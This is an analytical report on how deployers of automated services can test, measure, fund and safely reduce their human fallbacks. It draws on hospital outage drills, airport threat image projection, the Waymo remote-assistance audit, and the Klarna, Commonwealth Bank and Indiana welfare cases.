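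Unlike a safety valve, a person can work around a fault, which helps in an emergency but can hide the fault in a test. If rehearsals succeed only because one experienced caseworker works around the problems, the agency should hold a rehearsal while she is on holiday.

Testing also gives staff practice, such as deciding 20 cases by hand, whereas testing a valve doesn't make it close any better. The results may overstate how well staff usually perform, though, since most people try harder when they know someone is watching.

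Some limits on testing apply to both people and machines. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody wants to start a fire on an offshore platform to test its fire detectors. They add that a test can introduce faults. For example, an office that redirects its phone line for a rehearsal may forget to switch it back.

### Test calls

In a test call, somebody poses as a member of the public and tries to reach a person. The caller can find out whether the number works, how long the wait is, and whether the agent can see the file. If the caller uses a dummy account with a deliberate mistake in it, they can also check whether the agent can correct the mistake and whether the correction reaches the payment system.

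Test callers should include people who have trouble with the automated system, because an employee who knows the menu by heart would miss most of what stops them. The White House also asks for tests of whether people with disabilities can find and use the fallback and request adjustments.

A handful of test calls is weak evidence that the fallback works. If one call in ten fails, five test calls have only a 41% chance of finding a failure, and 20 have an 88% chance. Even 20 successful calls in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The test calls should also cover evenings, Mondays and every language the office serves, because calls made only on quiet Thursday afternoons would miss failures that occur at other times.

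Test calls made one at a time can't show what happens when 500 people ring at once, and tests with a simple dummy account can't show how well staff judge a difficult file.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer that a manager places, unannounced, in a reviewer's ordinary work. Airports have used seeded cases for years because real bombs are so rare that baggage screeners get almost no practice at spotting them. A system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-rays of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When the screener spots the threat, the system reveals that it was fictional.

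Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the fictional threats have to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fictional threats.

That figure is reliable only if the fake images are realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's images. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. If screeners catch all the unrealistic images because they look wrong or are too easy, an overall rate of 88% means they catch only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz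 à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they want better images.

Caseworkers could also learn to recognise fake cases, for instance if every seeded claimant has a new account and no phone number. Old cases with the names changed are harder to spot than invented ones.

Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it. Researchers have found that radiologists, airport screeners and students miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes. Only one in ten ordinary trials contained a T. The researchers then added 50 trials with feedback. For about half of the students, every added trial contained a T, and for the others, half did. Both groups found more of the Ts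 in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit was narrow. In a further experiment with two targets, T and O, students improved most on the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling the letter they had come to expect, but didn't inspect more of the display. Finding a letter is very different from reading a benefits file, but the result suggests that an agency seeding only wage-averaging errors may train its reviewers to catch only those.

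Seeded cases should also include correct decisions that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get full marks. One person's score is only an estimate, so someone who gets 44 of 50 seeded cases right (88%) could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 76% to 94%. The agency also has to keep seeded cases out of its payment system and its published statistics.

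### What happens when hospital records fail

A drill is a planned exercise in which staff run the human process as if the automation had failed. Much of what researchers know about drills comes from hospitals, where electronic patient record systems fail often enough to study. Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar write in *Understanding the scope of downtime threats* that staff in an outage suddenly have to use paper methods they rarely practise.

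Among 76 reports of patient safety events during outages of electronic records, 35 indicated that the hospital had no outage procedure or that staff didn't follow it. Only 21 described a procedure that staff carried out successfully. Laboratory orders and results accounted for nearly half of the events. These reports can't be used to estimate how often procedures fail in general, because an outage that harms nobody may never be reported. But having a procedure isn't enough, since something still went wrong in the 21 cases where staff followed one.

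*A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared the paper drug charts from an unplanned outage in critical care at a London teaching hospital with the electronic prescriptions. It found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy for 47 patients. Pharmacists had double-checked the paper charts, but not consistently, because of when the outage happened. A benefits office could similarly check the decisions on its paper forms against its electronic records after every outage or drill.

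Outages also vary a lot in length. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a Swedish county of 457,000 people that lost its electronic records for several days, with no clear timetable for getting them back. A two-hour drill can't show the problems of a third day, when the forms have run out and the people who know the paper system need sleep.

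### What US guidance asks of hospitals

The US government's office for health information technology, ONC, publishes a self-assessment checklist for hospitals. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) suggests how often to test each part of the fallback.

| Part of the fallback | Suggested frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Read-only copy of patient records | At least weekly |
| Full restoration from the off-site backup | At least monthly |
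| Backup generator | At least monthly |
| Backup computer site | At least quarterly |
| Staff, in an unannounced drill | At least yearly |

So staff get the fewest tests, although ONC itself warns that many organisations probably have employees who don't know how to work on paper. One practical reason is that a drill takes nurses away from patients, while a technician can check a database without disturbing anyone. But the proof-test formula implies more frequent tests for whatever develops faults most often, and in a hospital with high turnover that may well be the staff.

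ONC also recommends a pocket reference card for outages, enough paper forms in each ward to last eight hours, and reliable access to the emergency login, which may differ from the everyday one. AMC PSO's *EHR Downtime*, advice from a US patient safety organisation, adds that drills should cover different times and places, and that clinicians whose usual shift never has a drill should contact the team in charge.

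ONC calls for an in-depth review of the causes after an unexpected outage of more than 24 hours. An analysis of Dutch hospitals found 39 IT failures between 2000 and 2020 that closed an emergency department, and staff resolved 36 of them within hours. A hospital that followed the 24-hour threshold literally would therefore skip the review for most such failures, even though it could learn from them.

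### Whether drills help

The clearest measurements come from a Swiss study, *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues, 2022), in which four hospital pharmacies responded to two simulated disasters at least four months apart. The scenarios were a major road accident and a terrorist attack, each with about 50 casualties.

The pharmacies completed 69% of the actions the assessors expected in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The average time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved the one it had.

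There was no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from practice rather than the new plans. This hardly matters to a deployer, because the drill prompted the plans. It matters more that the second exercise came while the first was still fairly fresh in people's minds, so an agency that drills once every three years shouldn't expect the same gain to last.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, describe a less disruptive exercise at a South Korean hospital. Sixty employees sat in a computer room and guided seven simulated patients through a virtual copy of the building, completing all seven cases. The exercise took about 80 staff hours, compared with 150 for the previous year's conventional drill, but the same 60 people took part in both, so some of the saving may reflect experience.

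The exercise did find faults. The emergency prescription program lacked the labels that staff normally use to separate laboratory, pharmacy and radiology orders, and some menus didn't match people's roles. But the exercise had 60 people managing only seven patients, so it showed little about whether staff could handle the hospital's usual load of about 3,500 outpatient visits a day.

Most drills also begin with an announcement that the system is down. Bae and colleagues cite a German exercise with no such announcement, in which patient monitors seemed to work but showed manipulated data. Only about 60% of the 20 intensive care nurses recognised that something was wrong with the equipment. A benefits agency could run a similar drill by giving its reviewers a batch of plausible but wrong decisions and timing how long it takes someone to raise the alarm. MiDAS failed by producing decisions like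 these, so a drill that began by announcing an outage would not have prepared anyone for it.

### Live switch-overs

In a live switch-over, the deployer turns the automation off for a while and staff serve real people without it. This finds faults that a simulation can miss, such as a printer that only works through the main system.

Planned maintenance is a convenient time to test the fallback. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 am, with 1,936 inpatients in the building and four emergency operations under way. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through the backup system, which took nearly 19 minutes on average from issue to completion. The shutdown showed that the backup works and roughly how slow it is, but not how it would perform in an unexpected outage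 at 11 am.

A deployer can limit the risk by switching off only part of the service. Suppose the office with 15 staff and 600 conversations an hour turns its chatbot off for a tenth of customers for one hour. Staff receive 54 cases on top of the usual 60 and can handle 90 in total, so 24 people are waiting at the end of the hour. The queue should clear in about 48 minutes. If it takes three hours, the company has learned that its staffing plan is wrong by making only a few dozen customers wait.

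Still, the test disrupts service for those customers, and for some services even a small disruption is too much. Shutting down and restarting an industrial plant is itself risky, so operators test valves by moving them only part of the way. An agency should keep urgent cases out of the test and decide beforehand how long the queue can get before it switches the automation back on.

### What the audit of Waymo covered

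An outside auditor can check things that a deployer's own tests miss, and has less reason to be lenient. But the findings apply only to what the auditor examined.

In November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that its remote assistance programme had passed an independent audit by TÜV SÜD, a large testing and certification company. TÜV SÜD reviewed how robust and safe Waymo's training and working practices were and spent several days watching the operation. It confirmed that these practices followed the best practice on remote assistance published by AVSC, an industry consortium. A separate audit covered Waymo's safety case, the company's formal argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without anyone behind the wheel.

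The announcement doesn't include the number of agents, their response time or how many requests the programme can handle at once. TÜV SÜD may have looked at some of these, but Waymo claimed only that its policies and practices matched the industry's guidance. A programme can match that guidance and still fall behind when several hundred cars request help together. Even if the agents were well trained and followed their procedures throughout the blackout, the cars would still have waited.

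Waymo also said in the announcement that the car stays in control at all times and doesn't rely solely on the agent's answer. During the blackout, some cars sat at dark intersections until an agent answered. An auditor could have tested this by asking what a car does if nobody replies for five minutes, and what the fleet does if 500 cars get no reply.

TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's programme for emergency services as well, but city dispatchers who called the company during the blackout spent long periods on hold. An audit of a fallback should include at least one test under heavy load, and the published summary should give the load and the result. Otherwise readers will take a certificate for good training as proof of sufficient capacity.

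### Measuring ordinary performance

Between tests, a deployer can learn a good deal from everyday records, if it chooses the measures with some care.

Average waits hide the worst ones. If 95 people wait one minute each and five wait an hour, the mean is just under four minutes. The maximum shows that somebody waited an hour, but not whether it was one person or five, so the deployer should also publish the share of people who waited longer than its limit. It should give separate figures for people who gave up and people who came back with the same problem.

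The time to full correction runs from the complaint until the money arrives or the account works again. A common mistake is to count only finished cases. Suppose reviewers find 100 wrong decisions in January and the agency corrects 80 of them in ten days on average, while the other 20 are still open after 90 days. The average for finished cases is ten days, but the average for all 100 is at least 26 days and keeps rising while the 20 stay open.

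Comparing outcomes by group requires more than comparing the success rates of appeals, because some groups may appeal less often than others. Suppose the software makes 1,000 wrong decisions about native speakers and 1,000 about people who struggle with the language. Native speakers appeal 20% of theirs and the others appeal 5%. If reviewers correct 80% of the appealed decisions in each group, 160 native speakers get a correction but only 40 of the others do.

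A count of how often people help the software can be hard to interpret. In its filing on the blackout, Waymo told California's regulator that it can't always be certain whether a stopped car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. A high count may therefore include many interventions that made no difference.

### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed automated decisions that human reviewers change. It is easy to calculate, but on its own it does not measure the software's error rate or how independent the reviewers are.

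In this invented example, two offices each make 10,000 automated decisions. For simplicity, reviewers never change a decision that was right.

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against right decisions | 98 | 400 |
| Decisions that reviewers change | 90 | 60 |
| Overturn rate | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 110 | 1,940 |

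The share of decisions that reviewers change can be a misleading measure of how well an office works. Office A's software is right 98% of the time, half of the people with a good reason to appeal do so, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the errors that reach them. Yet they change nearly half the decisions they see, which looks bad. Office B's software is wrong in one case out of five, few of the people it wrongs manage to appeal, and reviewers miss most of the errors that reach them. Because they change a small share of the decisions they see, Office B would look better in an annual report.

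To tell the two apart, each office can thoroughly check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. In a sample of 400, office A should find about four wrong decisions and office B about 77. A sample of 100 would be enough to distinguish the offices, with about one wrong decision in A and 19 in B, but 400 gives a better estimate of how many people need help. Four errors in 400 would suggest that about 0.3% to 2.5% of office A's unappealed decisions are wrong.

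That sample shows how accurate the software is and how many victims never complain, but not how well the reviewers work. To measure that, a second reviewer should recheck some of the rejected appeals without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. About 9% of the rejections are wrong in office A, and about 26% in office B. Seeded cases can provide the same information faster because the right answer is already known.

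The people who check the sample need evidence that the software didn't use. In Michigan, reviewers eventually reversed 85% of the unappealed fraud findings that the computer had made alone. A random sample of 50 such findings in the first months would probably have contained about 42 that were wrong. Checking all 50 at three hours each would have taken 150 hours, less than six weeks' work for one employee. But if the reviewers had relied on the same averaged wages as the computer instead of asking for payslips, they would have confirmed many of its mistakes.

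### What to publish

The White House's Blueprint, which is voluntary, recommends that deployers report publicly on the human fallback at regular intervals for as long as the system is in use. The reports should include the number and type of requests for human help, any repeat requests, the mean wait for each type and the maximum wait. They should also cover who chooses the human alternative and how much extra trouble it causes them. The data should be machine-readable so that outsiders can compare deployers.

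The list is good but has two gaps. It covers the fallback's effectiveness only in general terms and omits the error rate among unappealed decisions, which would distinguish office A from office B. It also omits the number of staff and the largest surge they could handle.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish, twice a year, how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what qualifications, training and support those people have. Platforms also report the median time they take to decide a complaint and how many of their decisions they reverse.

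The breakdown by language is useful because a large total can hide a language that almost nobody on the staff can read. The headcount still has to be compared with the workload, since two moderators may be enough for a language with 30 reports a day but far too few for one with 3,000. A median can also hide long delays, because nearly half of all complaints could take a year without changing it. The Blueprint's maximum wait would show those delays.

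Publishing the figures gives managers a reason to improve them rather than the service, for instance by closing cases early. An outside check helps, and Spain's customer service law requires one every year. Random sampling is harder to manipulate than an overturn rate, as long as someone other than the reviewers' manager draws the sample.

### When to test, and who has to act

A deployer can rearrange the proof-test formula to choose a test interval. If it accepts a chance P that a fault has disabled the fallback, it should run full tests about every 2P/λ years, where λ is the number of faults per year. With one fault every two years and a limit of 5%, the interval is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The deployer won't know its fault rate at first, so it should log every fault that a test or an outage reveals and recalculate. If it finds one fault a year, the interval drops to about five weeks.

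Few offices could hold a complete rehearsal every ten weeks, so most of them will need a mixture. A reasonable starting point for a benefits agency would be:

- an automatic check of phone lines and emergency logins every day
- test calls every week, at varying hours
- a few seeded cases for each reviewer every month
- a random sample of unappealed decisions every quarter
- a drill on a different shift every six months
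- a limited live switch-over once a year

This schedule is a judgement, because no study has compared different frequencies for this kind of work. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a Saudi pilot study, also gives twice-yearly drills as an example of frequent practice. The daily and weekly checks catch simple faults, such as a dead phone line, so the agency doesn't waste an expensive drill finding them.

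The agency should run an extra test after events such as an outage, a near miss, a major software update, a change of supplier or phone system, a reorganisation, the departure of several experienced staff, or a large increase in the number of cases the software handles. The proof-test formula assumes that each repair fully restores the equipment, which is optimistic for an office, so after a failed test the agency should repeat the part that failed, preferably with different people.

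Somebody also has to decide during an emergency when to switch to the fallback and when to switch back. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, an Austrian study of laboratories, calls for explicit responsibility for these "go/no-go" decisions. ONC suggests a written policy that names the clinical and technical leads. Drills should include their deputies, since a lead may be unavailable when the system fails.

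Test results should go to someone who can spend money and restrict the software. ONC wants a hospital's top leadership to monitor unplanned outages and check whether the follow-up prevents them from recurring, and the Blueprint recommends oversight bodies with the power to change the human process. Each fault needs a named owner, a deadline and a retest. If the owner misses the deadline, the manager of the fallback should be able to let the software decide fewer cases alone until staff pass the test.

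## Paying for, reducing and retiring the fallback

Test calls, drills and manual cases cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. If a deployer leaves them out of the automation budget, somebody has to ask for the money later, when the software has a good record and the fallback looks idle. Funding is easier to decide at launch, when the deployer is already working out how much the software will save.

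### A simple comparison

As protection against failures, a fallback pays for itself if

$$C < f \times L \times s$$

Here C is the yearly standby cost, f is the number of failures per year, L is the loss per failure, and s is the share of that loss the fallback prevents. C covers reserve staff, practice, drills and spare equipment, but not the staff who handle everyday requests and appeals, whom the deployer would need even if the software never failed.

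Failures differ enormously in size, so the deployer should do a separate calculation for each kind. The table gives invented low and high estimates for a benefits agency.

| Kind of failure | Failures per year | Loss per failure | Share prevented | Loss prevented per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outage of an hour | 1 to 4 | $10,000 to $30,000 | 40% to 60% | $4,000 to $72,000 |
| Outage of two days | 0.2 to 0.5 | $200,000 to $600,000 | 40% to 60% | $16,000 to $180,000 |
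| Months of wrong decisions | 0.01 to 0.05 | $20 million to $80 million | 25% to 60% | $50,000 to $2.4 million |
| Total | | | | $70,000 to $2.65 million |

If standby costs $300,000 a year, the fallback costs more than four times what it saves on the low estimates and saves almost nine times its cost on the high ones. The true value is probably in between, since the agency is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about everything. But most of the benefit (about 70% of the low total and 90% of the high one) comes from the last kind of failure, which happens at most once in 20 years.

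The agency's records are little help in estimating the risk of such a rare failure. Even if months of wrong decisions happen once every 20 years on average, there is a 61% chance that a given ten-year period contains no such failure. A manager who relied on records from such a period would put a zero in the third row. The other two rows add up to $252,000 at most, so the manager would conclude that the fallback is a waste of money.

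The agency can ask how often a large failure would have to happen to justify the cost of the fallback. If such a failure costs $40 million and the fallback prevents 40% of that loss, the fallback breaks even at one failure every 53 years. The agency can't measure a rate that low, but it can ask whether it is confident that its software will have large failures less often than that. Disasters at other agencies are better evidence here than its own decade without one.

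Estimates of the share of the loss that a fallback prevents should allow for dormant faults. If a working fallback would prevent half the loss, but it is out of order 21% of the time because the agency tests it only once a year, it prevents about 40% on average.

### When somebody else bears the loss

These figures include everyone's losses, including claimants'. If the agency bears only 10% of them, the fallback saves it about $265,000 a year even on the high estimates, which is less than the standby cost. A manager who looks only at the agency's budget would cut the fallback, although it might save the public more than $2 million a year.

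The deployer's share of the loss may be less than 10%. NATS paid a penalty equal to about 2% of what its flight-planning failure cost everyone. Compensation can make a deployer bear more of the loss, but it often comes too late to influence the budget. In Michigan, a court approved the MiDAS settlement more than eight years after the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings. An automatic payment for each day a benefit is late would affect the budget in the same year. A legal minimum for staffing or recovery time makes the deployer pay for the fallback regardless of who bears the loss.

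### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job people do, according to Fortune (2025). In May he told Bloomberg that the company had cut costs too far. Cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", he said, which lowered quality. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

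Later accounts, such as IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned*, say that Klarna started rehiring for the roles it had cut. The original interview, in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), describes a smaller change, a pilot with two agents who logged in remotely. Klarna hoped that such workers would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" it used through outside contractors. It had therefore kept a large human fallback, and the pilot was mainly a plan to staff it differently. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents.

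Klarna's use of AI kept growing. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). He added that he didn't think hiring was the right approach at that point. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that he expects the workforce to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because Klarna doesn't replace people who leave.

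Customers haven't left in large numbers. Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active consumers in the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier, and 12% more revenue, though it still made a net loss. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of its service, because Klarna says its network of merchants is its main source of new customers, and a shopper who first encounters Klarna at a checkout doesn't know how it will handle a disputed payment. The time Klarna takes to correct a wrong charge would be much better evidence.

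### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. A new AI voice bot on the customer enquiries line was to replace 45 of them, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles They Thought Robots* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union's members said calls were rising, and in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* they described managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

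Both sides could have been right, because if the bot takes 2,000 calls a week while customers make 3,000 more, staff get 1,000 more calls than before. A deployer that wants to cut jobs has to count the calls that still reach staff, over a period long enough to include the busy weeks.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed the decision on 21 August. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the 45 employees. They could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

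The reversal saved those 45 jobs, but the bank kept automating its customer service. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a person, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. In July Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who had answered the bank's online chats had lost their jobs. They worked for a contractor in Johannesburg, so the bank's own headcount doesn't reflect the cut. The bank handles more than two million voice and chat conversations a month. If the chatbot's rate held for all of them, about 200,000 a month would still need a person.

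The union counts more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026, and the bank says over 500 of the people affected moved to other roles (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). Many of these were technology jobs that didn't involve answering customers. The union attributed only six of about 120 cuts in April to automation (The Business Times, *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*). But the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, expects AI to do more of the work. He wrote in May that some teams would shrink and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers" (The Straits Times, *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*).

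### Indiana

Indiana's experience was far more expensive. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise how it decided who qualified for welfare. Applicants would deal with a central, remote service instead of a local caseworker. According to a summary of the court record by Midpage, a legal research service, the new system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties and had persistent trouble with late decisions, data errors, staff turnover and its call centre, where some callers got no answer.

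In July 2009, IBM and the state agreed on a plan to correct the problems. The state ended the contract that October, less than three years after it began, and changed to a hybrid system that brought back local caseworkers alongside the new technology.

IBM and Indiana sued each other. After a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled mostly for IBM in 2012. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote, according to Law360 (2012), and he blamed both government policy and corporate ambition. The dispute over whether IBM's breach was serious enough to justify ending the contract reached the state's highest court in 2016. In June 2019 that court upheld the judgment against IBM, including $125 million in direct damages for the state (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019).

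The appeal court treated the hybrid system as essentially the same as the one IBM had promised. But Justice Slaughter, in a partial dissent, called it the more expensive approach (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019). If he was right, the state could never have got a working service at the original price, because the savings depended on leaving out local staff that the service turned out to need.

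Removing local caseworkers wasn't the only cause of the trouble. The 2007–09 recession, disaster relief work and a new health programme all added cases, according to another summary on Midpage. But a welfare agency needs spare capacity in a recession, so its plans have to work in bad years too. The gradual rollout limited the harm, since 33 counties never switched over. The damages in the case went to the state, and the applicants who had waited too long for food or medical aid weren't parties to it.

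The three organisations had very different amounts to rebuild. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, while the 45 employees were still available. Klarna still had thousands of contracted agents. Indiana had to restore local service across more than half the state, and spent most of a decade in court over the cost.

### How common such reversals are

Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers on AI job cuts in 2026. Press reports disagree on how many said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* gives 32% of all the managers, while another IBTimes UK article gives 32% of the managers who had made such cuts. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* gives about 29%.

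Robert Half's 32% could be a share of all its employers or only of those that made people redundant because of AI. If it covers only those that made cuts, about one in three of them reversed course. If it covers all employers, the share depends on how many made cuts. Orgvue, a workforce analytics company, found that 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI. If the same were true of Robert Half's employers, about four in five of those that made cuts would have reversed course.

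Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, surveyed 600 human resources leaders involved in AI layoffs. About two-thirds said their company had refilled at least a quarter of the roles it had cut. Both Careerminds and Robert Half have a commercial interest in the subject, and neither survey shows whether service got worse before the rehiring.

Employment records give a much lower figure. Visier, a workforce data company, examined 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that employers had rehired about 5.3% of the people they laid off, according to Fakty's *ШІ не виправдав очікувань* (2025), a Ukrainian report on Axios's story. The data appear to cover layoffs for any reason, and they don't count posts refilled with someone new, so the rate of reversal for AI cuts could be well above 5%. In October 2026, the Associated Press said it was still unclear how common such reversals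 are, in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*. One expert told the agency that companies tend to reverse such cuts quietly.

Many companies have cut support staff without obvious disaster. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had reduced its customer service workforce, including contractors, from about 50,000 to 40,000 over several years. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 350 large organisations, about 80% of which had cut staff as part of their AI plans. It found no meaningful link between deeper cuts and better financial results. That undermines the promise of large savings, but it is little evidence that the cuts did harm. Financial results also don't include the losses of customers who gave up on a refund.

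Many other companies have kept their staff. In an earlier Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount while moving to AI. Ingka, the largest IKEA franchisee, had a chatbot answering about 47% of enquiries by 2023 and retrained some 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026). Those workers could answer routine questions again in an outage, if Ingka kept their logins active and gave them some practice. Keeping them in reserve would cost very little because their design work already earns their wages.

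### The case for fewer people, or none

There is a serious argument that many deployers should spend less on human fallback, because people can be worse at the job than the software, especially when they rarely do it. Suppose a benefits office loses its software for two hours, and out-of-practice staff decide cases by hand and get 20% of them wrong. If the decisions could have waited two hours, the office would have done less harm by closing. NATS had a similar worry about entering flight plans by hand in large numbers.

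A human fallback is also slow to scale up. At NATS, people could enter less than a tenth as many flight plans as the software could. A second automated system could take over the whole load in seconds, without extra desks or staff called in from holiday. It doesn't get worse from disuse between failures, and the deployer can test it every night on the previous day's cases without making anyone wait.

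The deployer might also do more good by spending the money on preventing failures. In the agency's example, the fallback prevents perhaps 40% of the loss from a large failure. If spending the same $300,000 on software tests halved the number of such failures, it would prevent 50% of the loss from them. The few lines of code that would have stopped the NATS failure would have cost far less than 200 extra staff.

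And some services, such as a shop's shoe recommendations, need no fallback beyond a safe stop.

This argument is much stronger than it was two years ago. Commonwealth Bank's figure of nearly nine in ten conversations and IBM's claim that its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine personnel questions are both too high to dismiss, although they come from the companies themselves. A deployer that justifies its human staff by listing what the software can't do needs to recheck that list every year, and some cases on it will move to the software.

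A second automated system will therefore often be the better choice for taking over routine work. The argument is less convincing for contested decisions. A claimant who says the software is wrong has good reason to want a reviewer that doesn't share its faults, and somebody has to be answerable for the result. Gathering and reading the evidence doesn't by itself require a person, since an automated reviewer could ask an employer for a payslip and read it. The law may require one, however. Under the EU's platform rules, for example, only a person may decide to suspend a worker's account.

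A second system also does little for people who can't use the first unless it reaches them in another way. Another app wouldn't have helped the Colorado applicants who had no smartphone, but a voice system on an ordinary phone line might have.

Prevention is limited too, because engineers mostly prevent failures they can imagine. NATS's engineers, for example, did not anticipate the flight plan that stopped their software. Keeping a general reserve of people is less efficient than preventing any known fault, but the reserve can help when an unknown one occurs.

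### Whether the second system is independent

The promise of a second automated system depends on the two not failing together. Engineers describe this with a number β, the fraction of each system's failures that come from a shared cause. If each system is out of action for a fraction p of the time, both are down together for about

$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

Suppose the automated system and its fallback are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent (β = 0), both are down 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), both are down for about nine and a half hours a year. A small proportion of shared failures therefore removes most of the benefit of independence, and making each system slightly more reliable won't restore it.

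NATS's backup was a copy of the main system, so nearly any software fault that stopped one would also stop the other (a β close to 1). Two AI services can fail together if they share an underlying model, cloud host, login system or customer database. A deployer can find most of these shared parts by asking each supplier what it depends on. It should then switch off each one in a test to see what happens.

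Shared errors are harder to find than shared outages, because two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Suppose the first model gets 2% of cases wrong and the second 3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in six of 10,000 old cases. If the deployer instead finds 80, the second model is also wrong in 40% of the cases the first gets wrong, instead of the expected 3%. The deployer should also check whether the two give the same wrong answer, because if their answers differ, it can at least notice the disagreement and send the case to a person.

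People can make the same errors as the automation, as Michigan's staff did when they applied the averaging rule. So a deployer should measure this overlap for its human reviewers too, and not assume that their errors are independent of the system's.

### Evidence for a reduction

A fallback does several jobs, so evidence that supports cutting one part of it may be irrelevant to another. To reduce the reserve for outages, the deployer needs a test in which the replacement carried the full load, or in which the service stopped and restarted without serious harm. To reduce human review, it needs results from contested cases, broken down by group, in which the replacement did at least as well as practised staff. Seeded cases and random samples of unappealed decisions can provide much of the evidence about review.

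A low number of requests for a person is evidence that few people need the fallback only if the number stays low after the deployer has made the option prominent for a few months.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how rare the feared error is. To be 95% confident that a serious error happens in fewer than one case in 1,000, the deployer needs about 3,000 representative cases with no such error. Most large deployers can collect that many. They can't do the same for a failure that happens once in 20 years, because they would expect to wait 20 years to see even one. For such failures they have to rely on stress tests, the experience of others and a cautious estimate of the loss.

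### Making the cut in steps

An agency can test a cut to its reserve staff in drills before making it. If it thinks 12 people could do the work of the current 20, it can tell eight to sit out the next two drills. If the other 12 miss the target, the agency still has all 20.

If the drills go well, the agency can give the eight people other work but keep their access, and send them enough manual cases to stay in practice for another full year, so that it covers the busiest season. It should give up the posts only after that year. Before each stage, it should write down what result would bring the people back, such as missing the waiting-time standard two months in a row, and who can order their return. Otherwise managers will be tempted to explain away each bad month.

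The longer a step takes to undo, the smaller it should be. If the agency needs six months to hire and train a caseworker, a mistaken cut leaves the public without enough caseworkers for at least six months. An agency with branches can also start with a few of them, as Indiana did, but it should wait for good results before expanding to others. By the time Indiana halted its rollout, its troubled system covered almost two-thirds of the counties.

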